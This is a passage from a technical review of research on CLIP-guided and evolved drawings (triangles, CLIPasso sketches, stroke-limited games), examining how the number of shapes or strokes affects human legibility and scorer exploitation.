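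The cap's effect therefore depends on the budget. With only 10 triangles, at least 35% of the noise shows through everywhere, so the whole picture stays faint. A larger N allows stronger colors as well as more shapes, so comparing runs with different values of N doesn't isolate the effect of the number of shapes.

Tian and Ha published no runs with one of these safeguards removed, so we can't tell from their pictures how much each contributes. Without augmentation, CLIPDraw's curves formed nonsense images that still scored highly, which suggests that the crops matter a lot.

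### Copying a picture with more triangles

Since N is an upper limit, a program with 200 triangles can reproduce any picture made with 10 by making the other 190 transparent. The best achievable score therefore cannot fall as N rises. If raising N gives a worse picture, either the search missed a better arrangement or a higher score no longer means a better picture.

For the copying task, Tian and Ha defined fitness as 100% minus the pixel-by-pixel difference from the target. Each run lasted 10,000 steps.

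| Target | 10 triangles | 25 triangles | 50 triangles | 200 triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait of Darwin | 96.82% | 99.25% | 99.51% | 99.75% |
| Mona Lisa | 98.02% | 99.30% | 99.62% | 99.80% |
| Anime face | 94.97% | 98.17% | 98.80% | 99.07% |
| Landscape photograph | 97.07% | 98.83% | 99.08% | 99.25% |
| Impressionist painting | 98.82% | 99.23% | 99.34% | 99.48% |

Every increase in the number of triangles improved every copy, with the largest gains between 10 and 25 triangles. With 50 triangles, PGPE reached 99.62% and an older evolutionary algorithm reached 97.23%. The older algorithm still scored lower than PGPE after 56 times as many steps.

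These results show that PGPE can make use of 200 triangles when the score is reliable. The copying score can't be exploited, because a picture can reach 100% only by matching the target at every pixel. A high CLIP score doesn't guarantee that a picture matches its prompt.

### The poor picture of Tokyo

With CLIP as the scorer, more triangles did not always help. Tian and Ha ran several captions with 10, 25, 50 and 200 triangles, for 2,000 steps each. The program worked well with up to 50. With 200, the picture for a caption about Google's corporate headquarters improved, but the one for "A picture of Tokyo" came out poorly. Tian and Ha suggested that the program may have trouble composing triangles that overshadow one another too much, and left the question for future study.

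Another possible explanation is that the search over-optimized the CLIP score. The 200 triangles have 2,000 adjustable numbers, which may offer more ways to raise the score without drawing Tokyo. Comparing the scores of the 50-triangle and 200-triangle pictures would help to decide between the explanations. If the poor 200-triangle picture scored lower, the search failed to use the extra triangles, but if it scored higher, the program was probably exploiting CLIP. Tian and Ha reported no CLIP scores for these runs, so we cannot make this comparison from their data.

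The run may also have been too short. Tian and Ha found 2,000 steps sufficient for captions, but they observed this in runs with 50 triangles, and their copying runs were five times as long. The result could also be due to chance. When they repeated captions four times with 50 triangles, the pictures differed drastically from run to run, yet the comparison of budgets shows only one picture for each caption and number of triangles. The bad Tokyo picture is therefore weak evidence for any account of how large budgets affect the images.

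*Evolving Three Dimension (3D) Abstract Art* (Tian, 2023) later varied the number of triangles in a 3D arrangement. Each triangle is defined by 13 numbers, which CMA-ES adjusts to improve the match between the arrangement and a caption. CLIP measures this match by comparing the caption with each of the views from four virtual cameras. For the caption "Walt Disney World", the paper tested 10, 25, 50 and 100 triangles. A general outline appeared first, and finer details appeared as triangles were added. The paper reports no decline at 100.

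In another run, Tian gave two of the cameras the caption "an annoyed cat" and the other two "Walt Disney World". The program produced a single arrangement that, in Tian's judgment, fits both. So a limited number of triangles can still leave enough freedom to match two unrelated captions at once.

### Evolution and gradient descent on the same triangles

Tian and Ha also built a gradient-based version using the differentiable renderer nvdiffrast. They kept the crops, noise and opacity cap, and gave both versions 200 triangles.

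In the copying task, evolution reached slightly higher fitness than gradient descent, which tended to add textures missing from the target, especially in the background. Tian and Ha argued that evolution mainly adjusts where the triangles are placed, while gradient descent mainly adjusts how their transparent colors blend. This is plausible because moving a corner slightly changes only the pixels along the triangle's edges, while changing the color slightly affects every pixel inside it.

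Both versions had the same 2,000 adjustable numbers, so how much texture gets past a shape limit depends partly on the search.

Tian and Ha judged that evolution and gradient descent both produced pictures that matched the captions when CLIP was the scorer, but that evolution gave clearer abstractions with sharper boundaries between shapes. They described the gradient version only as "reasonably working" and noted that such combinations usually need more study to work ideally, so more tuning might have narrowed the difference. Without CLIP scores for the two sets of pictures, the comparison can't show whether either search exploited the scorer more.

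### No test of what people recognize

Tian and Ha describe their pictures as "aligned with human interpretation of language", but they ran no recognition study, so readers have to judge this for themselves. Readers see each caption beside its picture, which makes the subject easier to recognize. Pointed shapes under the words "Walt Disney World" easily pass for a castle, but without the caption they might suggest a church or a mountain range.

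Some of the captions would be hard to test. It is unclear what someone would have to recognize in a picture of "Self", and a human figure would fit both "Self" and "Human". "A picture of Tokyo" would be a better test if people had to choose between Tokyo and other large cities. Tian did not survey viewers of the three-dimensional art either.

### Neural visual grammars

In *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders*, Fernando, Eslami and colleagues (2021) had already evolved images from shapes with a similar scorer. They evolved a system that places the strokes, rather than evolving each stroke's position directly.

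Their encoding builds on Lindenmayer systems, which are sets of rules for expanding a short string into a branching structure such as a plant. The neural version replaces the written rules with LSTMs, which are neural networks that process a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory of earlier items. The LSTMs expand an input string into objects, the objects into strokes, and the strokes into lines. Evolution changes both the string and the networks.

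A single change can therefore move or reshape many lines together, whereas changing one number in Tian and Ha's encoding affects one triangle. Tian and Ha wrote that the grammar is good at patterns with complex spatial relations. The number of strokes it draws also isn't tied to the number of adjustable values, so the stroke count is a poor measure of the size of the search.

The scorer is a dual encoder like CLIP, with one network for images and one for text, but it was trained on ALIGN, a different collection of images and captions. The search consists of about 100,000 binary tournaments. In each, the program scores two candidates and replaces the loser with a mutated copy of the winner.

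Fernando and colleagues reported several failures:

- When they evolved single pixels instead of strokes, the results were extremely adversarial, meaning that they satisfied the scorer without showing the subject.
- In a run for "scream", the score kept rising while the picture came to resemble its title less. They treated this as overfitting and began to score randomly distorted views of each picture.
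- They removed marks from a picture of an apple to find out which ones affected its score. Two purple marks that had nothing to do with an apple turned out to matter.
- Some runs settled on a background color that raised the score early and then could not move on to a better picture.

Pixels gave much worse images than strokes, which supports using strokes. But the "scream" run shows that strokes from a structured grammar can still exploit a scorer. Fernando and colleagues watched the score rise as the image got worse, evidence that is missing for the picture of Tokyo. Their remedy was augmentation, as in CLIPDraw, not fewer strokes.

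The apple is hard to classify as either an exploit or a successful drawing, because a picture can show its subject and still get part of its CLIP score from marks that mean nothing to people. A recognition survey would count such a picture as legible but would not detect those marks.

### An artist's line drawings and two AI judges

More recent studies combine evolutionary search with methods of evaluating images other than a plain similarity score. *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model* (Krol and McCormack, 2026) tested two such methods on a drawing program that a professional artist had built and used for exhibited work. The program imitates a harmonograph, a 19th-century device that draws with swinging pendulums. It has 17 adjustable numbers, fewer than are needed to define two of Tian and Ha's triangles. Because the drawings are abstract, the study compared the methods'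 results with the artist's preferences instead of asking people to name a subject.

One judge was CLIP-IQA, which scores an image against two opposite texts, such as "Good Design" and "Bad Design". If s₁ and s₂ are the image's CLIP scores for the two texts, the result is

e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂))

CLIP scores are so close together that this formula alone would give values near 0.5. The study reports values around 0.85, so the program presumably multiplies the scores by a large factor before applying it.

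The other judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that takes images and text and answers in words. It compared drawings two at a time and gave a reason before choosing. A rating system for competitive games then turned the results into a ranking. The artist ranked the same 100 designs through 1,500 comparisons.

Both judges' rankings of the designs correlated with the artist's, at 0.79 for CLIP-IQA and 0.80 for the vision-language model, compared with 0.06 to 0.43 for four older measures of visual complexity. The judges agreed less with the artist about which designs were best. Neither judge's top five included any of the artist's top five. Each judge's top ten shared only one design with the artist's top ten, and each judge's top twenty shared nine with the artist's top twenty.

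Agreement between the judge and the artist matters most for the highest-ranked designs, because evolution breeds new designs mainly from these. The 100 designs mixed curated examples with random ones, many of them messy. A judge could get a high correlation largely by separating the messy drawings from the orderly ones, even if it failed to identify the orderly drawings the artist liked best.

The artist then used CLIP-IQA and the vision-language model to evolve new designs. With CLIP-IQA, changing the texts made little difference, and "insect-like form" against "not insect-like form" produced nothing that resembled an insect. CLIP-IQA also scored one bad design higher (0.86) than a good one (0.84). Using the vision-language model gave the artist more control and produced some butterfly-like shapes. After several generations, however, the drawings often became too dark and dense, even with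 a prompt to avoid this.

The program produces a line drawing for any values of its 17 numbers, so it cannot produce scattered specks. But this small encoding did not stop the judge from favoring drawings that the artist disliked. The study involved only one artist and one drawing program, and it did not test whether a small encoding keeps a picture of a named subject legible.

In *Evolution & Foundation*, Banarse, Todd and colleagues (2026) did evolve named subjects. Dylan Banarse had also worked on the neural visual grammar. Their program builds three-dimensional forms from a grammar of simple shapes such as horns and spheres, and Google's Gemini model picks one image from each pair it is shown. A run has 16 forms, 200 generations and 1,600 comparisons. The researchers themselves judged that some runs produced convincing chickens and fly heads.

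Other runs got stuck. When the target was a diatom, a microscopic alga with a glass-like shell, Gemini often kept choosing spiky forms that looked like sea urchins, because they had the right symmetry and plenty of detail. In other cases, it kept choosing tight spirals like ammonite fossils, which the grammar produces easily. Every twenty generations, the program used a simple measure of visual complexity to decide two of the comparisons and add variety, but this did not always get the search unstuck.

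An image of a sea urchin that scores highest for diatoms is recognizable as something, unlike a field of specks. It is still an exploit in the sense used here, because it scores well but people don't recognize the intended subject in it. The grammar made meaningless noise unlikely, but it also made some wrong answers easy to reach.

Compact encodings can also produce noisy images. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) had vision-language models breed images on a copy of Picbreeder, a website where people once bred images themselves. A small neural network generates each image by calculating every pixel's color from its position. When Earle and colleagues gave the models a larger variety of personalities, measures of diversity improved, but "noisy, and potentially adversarial images" spread through the collection. The measure of quality,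 which relied on SigLIP 2, an image-text model similar to CLIP, held steady despite these images.

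## CLIPasso: photographs sketched in 4 to 32 strokes

CLIPDraw and the evolved triangles usually work from a caption, which leaves the pose, viewpoint and layout open. CLIPasso redraws a photograph in a small number of black curves. Vinker and colleagues released it in 2022 and tested it with 4, 8, 16 and 32 strokes. They also asked people what the sketches showed, which nobody had done for CLIPDraw or the triangles. Their results show how legibility changes with the number of strokes, and their experiments with the scoring method show how much of that legibility comes from the photograph.

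### How the program draws

The user supplies a photograph of an object and chooses the number of strokes. If the photograph has a background, a separate network removes it. The program places the strokes on the parts of the object that most affect CLIP's output, then adjusts them step by step as CLIPDraw does. At each step, it randomly distorts both the photograph and the sketch, runs them through CLIP's image encoder, and calculates a loss from the differences between the encoder's outputs.

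A run takes about 2,000 steps, or six minutes on one graphics processor, although most subjects become recognizable after 100 steps. The program usually makes three sketches from different starting positions and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

The loss has two terms. The semantic term compares the final vectors that CLIP produces for the photograph I and the sketch S:

L_semantic = 1 − cos(E(I), E(S))

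This is the CLIP score with a photograph in place of the text, subtracted from 1 so that a better match gives a lower number. The geometric term compares the two pictures at an earlier stage of the encoder:

L_geometric = ‖E₃(I) − E₃(S)‖² + ‖E₄(I) − E₄(S)‖²

E₃ and E₄ are the outputs of two intermediate layers of the encoder, a version of CLIP called ResNet101. The program minimizes

L_geometric + 0.1 × L_semantic

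The intermediate layers represent each area of the picture separately. If the photograph has an ear at the top left, a sketch with an ear at the bottom right gets a high geometric loss. The final vector summarizes the whole picture and keeps little information about position, so a sketch with whiskers and ears in almost any arrangement may have a final vector close to that of a cat photograph.

To choose the starting positions, CLIPasso uses another version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, which divides the photograph into 49 patches. The network's attention values indicate how much each patch contributes to the final vector. CLIPasso averages these values, multiplies them by a map of the photograph's edges and converts the result into probabilities, which it uses to pick one starting point per stroke. It then scatters the other three control points nearby.

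Starting positions matter because the optimizer often stops at a nearby acceptable arrangement instead of finding the best one. When Vinker and colleagues started 16 strokes at random places, the sketches often lacked eyes. In a portrait, too many strokes ended up in the hair. A poor drawing with few strokes can therefore result from bad starting positions, even if the same number of strokes could have shown the subject.

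Vinker and colleagues included the random distortions to prevent "adversarial sketches", which lower the loss but mean nothing to people. They therefore did not rely on a few thin black strokes alone to prevent exploits, even with a photograph as the target. They tested changes to the loss and the starting positions but published no sketches made without the distortions, so, as with CLIPDraw, nobody knows what 16 strokes would produce without them.

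### CLIPDraw's method with the same photographs and strokes

Vinker and colleagues also gave CLIPDraw photographs instead of captions. They limited it to 16 strokes of the kind CLIPasso uses, so both programs had 128 adjustable numbers. CLIPDraw's sketches contained recognizable parts of each subject but lost the overall structure, which CLIPasso's sketches kept.

The stroke budget cannot explain this difference, because it was the same for both programs. The main remaining differences are CLIPasso's geometric loss and its choice of starting positions. In another experiment, Vinker and colleagues kept CLIPasso's starting positions but calculated the loss from CLIP's final layer alone, which they describe as equivalent to using a text as the target. The drawings lost their spatial coherence but kept some features of the subject, such as a cat's whiskers. Good starting positions were therefore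 not enough to keep the drawings coherent.

Removing one term at a time gave a similar result. Without the semantic term, the sketches followed the photograph closely but sometimes missed features that identify the subject. Without the geometric term, animals still looked like the right kind of animal but no longer matched the photograph, and a human face became unrecognizable. The researchers made all these judgments themselves, by eye.

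The experiments bear on the argument that a small stroke budget forces the optimizer to draw the main shapes. When it had only the final vector to match, the optimizer drew meaningful features but did not have to arrange them into an animal. Someone might well still answer "cat" after seeing only whiskers. Vinker and colleagues gave no scores for these sketches and did not survey people about them, so it is unclear whether the sketches count as exploits.

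Even with 256 colored strokes, CLIPDraw failed to follow the geometry of its target photograph, and adding a caption to the photograph did not help.

When there is only a caption, an image generator can supply a picture for CLIPasso to sketch. *SketchFlow* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six prompts, including "Pikachu" and "Ghost", using SDXL to generate the pictures and CLIPasso to redraw each one with 16 strokes. The sketches often kept a plausible three-dimensional structure, but could lose simple features that identify the subject. A picture to follow therefore helps with layout, but does not indicate which details people need.

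### What people recognized

For their survey, Vinker and colleagues sketched 25 photographs, five each of cats, dogs, elephants, giraffes and horses. They sketched each photograph at all four stroke counts, which gave 100 sketches. Of the 121 participants, 60 judged these sketches and the rest judged drawings from two older programs.

In one task, people chose the animal from a list of the five names and "None". In the other, they tried to pick the original photograph from five photographs of the same kind of animal.

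| Strokes | Chose the right animal | Chose the right photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | 72% |
| 8 | 87% | 95% |
| 16 | 97.9% | 96% |
| 32 | 99.3% | 97% |

At 4 strokes, 53% of the answers were "None". People who named an animal were right 76% of the time, so only about 11% of all answers named the wrong animal. Most of the illegible sketches therefore looked like nothing in particular to people. At 8 strokes, "None" fell to 7% of the answers.

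The 4-stroke sketches still carried information about their photographs. People matched them to the right photograph twice as often as they named the right animal, probably by comparing poses and outlines. This fits the geometric loss, which rewards correctly placed lines whether or not they help identify the animal.

Some animals were much easier than others at 4 strokes. Cats and giraffes did better than average, while dogs and horses did worse. Vinker and colleagues suggest that a cat's triangular ears and a giraffe's long neck are easy to capture with a few lines. The short list of answers also helps, because a long neck rules out the other four animals but would not distinguish a giraffe from a llama or an ostrich.

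Vinker and colleagues argue that reducing the number of strokes forces them "to capture the essence of the object". Their example is a flamingo that loses its eyes, feathers and feet between 16 and 4 strokes but keeps its neck, legs and pose. In the survey, recognition fell with every cut in the number of strokes, so the 32-stroke sketches were the most legible. If the limit itself had kept the sketches legible, some of those should have begun to look like nonsense. But even 32 strokes is a fairly tight limit, far below the 256 curves with which CLIPDraw produced nonsense when it ran without augmentation.

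One of the older programs in the survey, a neural network that learned to trace contours from drawings made by people, uses neither CLIP nor a stroke budget. People named the right animal in 96.9% of its drawings and matched 99.1% of them to the right photograph. A line drawing can evidently be recognizable without a stroke budget if its lines follow the photograph closely.

The number of strokes is also an uneven measure of how much a drawing can contain. A person can draw a long, winding outline without lifting the pen, whereas a CLIPasso stroke has only four control points and can bend very little. Chen and Song (2023), in *Conditional Human Sketch Synthesis with Explicit Abstraction Control*, attribute CLIPasso's failure with very few strokes to this difference. They trained a generator on human sketches and judged that it can draw recognizable objects with a single stroke. The collapse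 at 4 strokes therefore applies to short, simple curves, and four longer lines might work much better.

### Why two classifiers disagree

Vinker and colleagues also ran two classifiers on sketches of 200 photographs from ten categories. One was a ResNet34 trained on human sketches. The other was the CLIP model ViT-B/32, which compared each sketch with texts such as "A sketch of a cat". The table also includes the results of the survey, which used a smaller set of animals.

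| Drawings | ResNet34 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sketches | 98% | 75% | No survey |
| CLIPasso, 16 strokes | 54% | 78% | 97.9% |
| CLIPasso, 32 strokes | 63% | 91% | 99.3% |
| Contour-tracing program | 61% | 60% | 96.9% |
| Program guided by a sketch classifier | 67% | 49% | 65% |

CLIP recognizes the 16-stroke sketches slightly more often than human sketches, but ResNet34 recognizes them far less often. One possible explanation is that CLIPasso optimizes its sketches to score well with CLIP, which inflates CLIP's recognition rate. Another is that ResNet34 does poorly on them because their style differs from that of the sketches it was trained on.

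The contour-tracing program helps to separate these explanations because it did not use CLIP. People recognized nearly all of its drawings, but ResNet34 classified only 61% of them correctly. ResNet34 therefore misclassifies many legible drawings in an unfamiliar style, and its 54% accuracy on CLIPasso's sketches is weak evidence of exploitation. The right category was also among its top three guesses for 75% of the 16-stroke sketches, so many of its mistakes were close.

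CLIP's results support the other explanation. People recognized the contour drawings and the 16-stroke sketches about equally well, but CLIP correctly classified 60% of the contour drawings and 78% of the sketches. With 32 strokes, the gap grew to 31 percentage points. CLIP seems to recognize CLIPasso's drawings more often than their legibility to people would suggest. The CLIP model tested here, ViT-B/32, was not the one used to calculate the loss, but both were trained on the same data.

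The last program in the table shows the same kind of bias, this time toward ResNet34, the classifier used in its training. It got the best ResNet34 result of all the programs, but people recognized only 65% of its drawings.

Both explanations therefore seem partly right, in that CLIP overrates CLIPasso's sketches and ResNet34 underrates them. The 16-stroke sketches were still not exploits, because people could recognize them. But the overrating makes CLIP a poor measure of how much the sketches improve. From 16 to 32 strokes, CLIP's accuracy rose by 13 points and people's by only 1.4, though people had almost no room left to improve.

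*SketchRef* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found another sign that a high CLIP score can be misleading. It compared eight programs that turn photographs into sketches, and gave CLIPasso 64 strokes. CLIPasso got the highest score when CLIP ViT-B/32 compared the sketches with category names, both for animals and for common objects. *SketchRef* also used a pose-estimation network to locate points such as eyes and joints in each photograph and its sketch. On this measure of structure, CLIPasso came sixth for animals and seventh for faces, and one of its sketches of a person had no right leg.

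The structural measure also has limits. Its correlation with ratings from people with art training was 0.66, and a pose-estimation network may miss a joint that a person would easily recognize from a few lines. Still, CLIP can evidently give a sketch a high score for matching its category name even when the sketch lacks an important part of the subject.

### A harder recognition test

In *SEVA*, Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) compared CLIPasso with people of ordinary drawing skill on a much wider range of subjects. They showed 5,563 people photographs of objects such as lions, banjos and cars, and gave them 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds to draw each one. This produced 89,797 usable sketches of 128 concepts. They then had CLIPasso draw each of the same 2,048 photographs with 4, 8, 16 and 32 strokes, producing 8,192 sketches.

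Other participants guessed what the sketches showed, 1,709 of them for a sample of 8,192 human sketches and 1,481 for the CLIPasso sketches. They typed each guess and selected a matching entry from a list of 1,854 object names, with up to five guesses per sketch.

For human sketches, the share of answers with the right name rose from 3.1% at 4 seconds of drawing to 8.2% at 8 seconds, 13.9% at 16 seconds and 19.9% at 32 seconds. CLIPasso's sketches were about as recognizable as human ones at the corresponding level, and the same concepts tended to be easy to recognize in both sets.

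These figures are far lower than the 99.3% in Vinker and colleagues' survey, but the two tests measure recognition differently. A person who saw a 32-stroke horse in the earlier survey chose among five animals. In *SEVA*, the answer had to match exactly one of 1,854 names, so a closely related name counted as wrong. Extra guesses also lowered the percentage, even when one of them was right. Random guessing would have scored about 0.05%, so even the 4-second sketches carried some information.

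Equal recognition rates don't mean that two sets of sketches look alike to people, because the wrong answers may differ. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore compared the full range of names that people gave to each set. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of percentages are. If P(x) is the share of answers naming x for the human sketches, Q(x) is the share for CLIPasso's, and M(x) is the average of the two, the distance is

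√( ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/M(x)] )

The distance is 0 when people give both sets of sketches the same names in the same proportions, and 1 when the names do not overlap. Suppose half of the answers for the human sketches of a lion are "lion" and half are "dog", while half of the answers for CLIPasso's sketches are "lion" and half are "sunflower". Both sets have a recognition rate of 50%, but the distance between them is √0.5, or about 0.71.

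The distance grew as the sketches became sparser. At 32 strokes, CLIPasso's drawings reminded people of much the same things as human drawings did, but at 4 strokes they reminded people of more things that human drawings didn't.

The instructions may explain part of this difference. Mukherjee and colleagues asked people to draw the concept as recognizably as possible and to use the photograph only as a reminder. A person with four seconds to draw a rabbit can ignore the photograph and draw two long ears. CLIPasso has to match the photograph, even if the pose is awkward, and its geometric loss gives no special weight to the parts people find most informative.

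Chance may also contribute, because answers for sparse sketches are spread over more names, and two samples of scattered answers will differ somewhat even if the sketches are equally suggestive. Comparing one half of the human sketches with the other half would measure this effect. A 4-second limit is also a different restriction from a 4-stroke limit, so the levels do not match exactly.

The result still weakens the idea that a tight budget makes CLIP and people agree on what is essential, because human and CLIPasso drawings were most alike in meaning when the budget was loosest. If they chose the same essential lines, the sparse sketches should have suggested similar things.

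### CLIPascene: closeness and simplicity

CLIPasso's only control is the number of strokes, which the user must choose in advance. In *CLIPascene*, a later program for sketching whole scenes, Vinker, Alaluf and colleagues argue that different pictures need different numbers of strokes and that the right number is hard to predict. They replaced this control with one for how closely the sketch follows the photograph and another for how many strokes remain visible.

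CLIPasso varies how closely a sketch matches the photograph by changing the layer of CLIP that compares them, while keeping the budget at 64 strokes. An early layer produces a sketch that follows the outlines of mountains on the horizon. With a deeper layer, the mountains drift from their position in the photograph but still look like mountains. The stroke budget alone is therefore a poor guide to how faithful a sketch will be.

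To vary the simplicity, a small neural network assigns each stroke a number pᵢ between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the stroke's width by this number, so a stroke with a value near 0 becomes invisible. For n strokes, the loss is

L_CLIP + L_sparse + (L_sparse / L_CLIP − r)², where L_sparse = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

L_CLIP measures the difference between the sketch and the photograph at the chosen layer. If 16 of 64 strokes are fully visible and the rest are invisible, L_sparse is 0.25. r sets the balance between the two, and a lower r gives a sparser sketch. The program lowers r in steps and adjusts the positions of the remaining strokes at each step.

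This replaces the fixed limit with a penalty for each stroke, so a stroke stays only if it improves the match with the photograph by more than the penalty. The method can remove useless strokes without anyone having to guess the right number, but it measures usefulness with CLIP. It would therefore keep a mark that improves CLIP's match for no reason a person can see, like the two purple marks that raised the evolved apple's score.

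### Newer sketching programs

Recent papers often report how the stroke count affects a model's score, but they rarely measure its effect on human recognition. Zhou and colleagues did so for NeuralSVG, a program that draws from captions, guided by an image generator. The table gives the mean CLIP scores of its drawings and of human doodles from the large QuickDraw collection.

| Drawings | Bus | Cat | Chair | Train |
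|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSVG, 4 strokes | 0.208 | 0.212 | 0.247 | 0.213 |
| NeuralSVG, 8 strokes | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.271 | 0.215 |
| NeuralSVG, 16 strokes | 0.219 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.221 |
| NeuralSVG, 32 strokes | 0.224 | 0.261 | 0.304 | 0.225 |
| Human doodles | 0.284 | 0.259 | 0.283 | 0.266 |

More strokes raised the score for every subject. Zhou and colleagues suggest that cluttered strokes may inflate CLIP scores, and NeuralSVG's chairs fit this suggestion. With 32 strokes, they scored higher than human-drawn chairs, although their lines took about 226 points to describe, compared with 29 for the human-drawn ones. But clutter alone does not reliably raise the score, because NeuralSVG's buses and trains were just as cluttered and scored well below the human doodles.

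Zhou and colleagues asked 42 people which of three programs had drawn the better sketch. For resemblance to the prompt, participants chose the researchers' own program, SketchFlow, 57% of the time and NeuralSVG 33% of the time. This comparison doesn't show whether anyone could name the subject without seeing the prompt. The researchers had also used CLIP scores to pick each program's best sketch out of ten before the survey.

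For some prompts, SketchFlow drew strokes that resembled the written prompt instead of the object, much as CLIPDraw writes captions. SketchFlow learned to draw from 24 million human doodles. It converts the CLIP vector of a prompt into the vector of a likely sketch and draws strokes to match, without adjusting the drawing to raise its CLIP score. CLIP's vectors can therefore lead a program to write words even when it does not optimize the score, and training on human drawings did not fully prevent this.

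*SketchXplain* (2026), which uses sketches to explain image classifiers' decisions, compares budgets of 4, 6, 12, 24 and 36 strokes. The sketches matched the photograph and the classifier better with more strokes, but the improvement leveled off after 12. In Vinker and colleagues' survey, recognition also improved most at the lowest budgets, though the two studies used different subjects and measures.

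### How CLIP rates the sketches that people could not name

Vinker and colleagues report classifier results only for CLIPasso sketches with 16 and 32 strokes, almost all of which people recognized. They report none for 4-stroke sketches, for which people named the right animal only 36% of the time, so we don't know whether the illegible sketches exploited CLIP scores or were failed drawings.

The closest evidence comes from *Emergence of Painting Ability via Recognition-Driven Evolution* (Lin, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which ran CLIPasso on 190 photographs from 40 categories and used CLIP ViT-B/32 to classify the sketches. CLIP classified 2.6% of them correctly at 4 strokes, 3.2% at 8, 10.5% at 16 and 27.9% at 32. If CLIP chose among the 40 categories, guessing would have given 2.5%, so its accuracy at 4 strokes was barely above chance.

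This suggests that 4-stroke sketches are usually failed drawings. But the photographs were much harder to sketch than Vinker and colleagues' animal photographs. Many showed complex scenes, and Lin, Gu and colleagues did not remove the backgrounds, which CLIPasso handles badly with few strokes. This probably helps explain why CLIP identified only 10.5% of these 16-stroke sketches, compared with 78% in the original study. Nobody asked people to name the new sketches, so it is unknown which were legible.

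CLIPasso optimizes similarity to a photograph, which is also different from naming a category. Chen and Song measured that similarity for 100 shoes using CLIP ViT-L/14, which was not used to make the sketches.

| Sketches of shoes | Similarity to the photograph | Right photograph among the ten best matches |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPasso, 1 stroke | 45.8 | 14% |
| CLIPasso, 4 strokes | 55.7 | 21% |
| CLIPasso, 16 strokes | 67.9 | 61% |
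| Human sketches | 53.3 | 20% |

With 4 strokes, CLIPasso's sketches scored slightly higher than human ones, so a strict stroke limit does not always keep the score low. However, four curves may be enough to show a shape as simple as a shoe, and Chen and Song did not test whether people recognized the sketches. CLIP also retrieved the right photograph about equally often from 4-stroke sketches and human ones, so the higher scores may reflect a real resemblance to the photographs.

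Human sketches that were not optimized for CLIP provide a baseline for its response to sparse drawings. *SEA* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied CLIP-type classifiers to human sketches of six concepts from *SEVA*. The average probability assigned to the right concept was 0.17 for 4-second sketches, 0.37 for 8 seconds, 0.64 for 16 seconds and 0.75 for 32 seconds. CLIP, like people, is therefore less confident about sparser human drawings. If it stayed confident about illegible 4-stroke CLIPasso sketches, the optimization would be the likely cause.

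Park and colleagues used these probabilities in a new measure of how efficiently a sketch conveys its subject. A vision-language model checks which expected parts are visible, such as a zebra's stripes or ears. A sketch scores high if the classifier is confident even though few parts are visible. In a human drawing, this usually means that the artist chose the right parts. But an exploit would also make the classifier confident with hardly any visible parts, so the measure could reward an optimizer for producing one.

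*SEVA* contains most of the data needed to settle the question. It has 2,048 CLIPasso sketches with 4 strokes and the names people gave them, and Mukherjee and colleagues have made their materials public. Someone could calculate CLIP scores for these sketches and compare those that people named correctly with those they did not. If both groups scored about the same, and as high as photographs or detailed sketches of the same objects, CLIP would be giving high scores to illegible drawings even at 4 strokes. If the illegible sketches scored clearly lower, the 4-stroke limit would have produced failed drawings without letting the optimizer exploit the score.

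## Two networks that learn to communicate with 20 straight lines

The CLIPDraw, evolved-triangle and CLIPasso methods adjust drawings to suit a fixed CLIP model. In a drawing game that Mihai and Hare published in 2021, the network that judges the drawings is trained together with the network that makes them. The two networks learn to communicate well through 20 straight black lines, but people cannot tell what the drawings show. This is a possible counterexample to the claim that limiting the number of strokes keeps drawings legible.

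### How the game works

One network, the sender, receives a photograph and outputs 80 numbers, the endpoint coordinates of 20 lines. A differentiable rasterizer draws the lines. The other network, the receiver, gets the drawing and a set of photographs and has to pick the photograph that the drawing stands for.

Both networks process images with the same copy of VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. VGG16 stays frozen during the game, and only the smaller layers added on top of it are trained. In the sender, these layers condense VGG16's output to 64 numbers and turn those into line coordinates. In the receiver, they produce a vector of 64 numbers for the drawing and one for each photograph. A photograph's score is the dot product of its vector and the drawing's, which is the numerator of the cosine formula. The receiver picks the photograph with the highest score.

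If x_y is the score of the right photograph and x_j the score of a wrong one, the loss is

l_game = Σ max(0, 1 − x_y + x_j), added up over all the wrong photographs

A wrong photograph adds nothing to the loss once its score is at least 1 below the right photograph's score. Gradients flow from the loss through the receiver and the drawing back to the sender, so training adjusts both networks at once. The loss has no term that rewards a drawing for resembling its photograph.

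Mihai and Hare tested three variants of the game with STL-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. In the original game, the receiver chooses from 100 photographs, including the one the sender received. The other two variants offer ten photographs, one from each class. The right answer is the sender's own photograph in one variant and a different photograph of the same class in the other. The table gives the success rates on photographs not used in training, averaged over ten training runs.

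| Game | Guessing | Game loss alone | With the perceptual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 100 photographs | 1% | 71.8% | 69.6% |
| Ten classes, same photograph | 10% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Ten classes, different photograph | 10% | 82.7% | 81.1% |

With the game loss alone, the networks succeeded far more often than guessing would, but Mihai and Hare found the drawings indecipherable.

### The perceptual loss

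To make the drawings easier to read, Mihai and Hare added a second loss, which compares the drawing with the photograph inside VGG16. It uses the outputs of five layers. For a drawing S and a photograph P,

l_perceptual = Σ_l [w_l / (H_l × W_l)] × Σ_(h,w) ‖Ŝ_l(h,w) − P̂_l(h,w)‖²

Ŝ_l(h,w) is layer l's output at one position in the drawing, scaled to length 1, and P̂_l(h,w) is the same for the photograph. Dividing by the height H_l and width W_l of the layer's grid averages the difference over all positions, and w_l sets how much the layer counts. CLIPasso's geometric loss makes a similar comparison inside CLIP.

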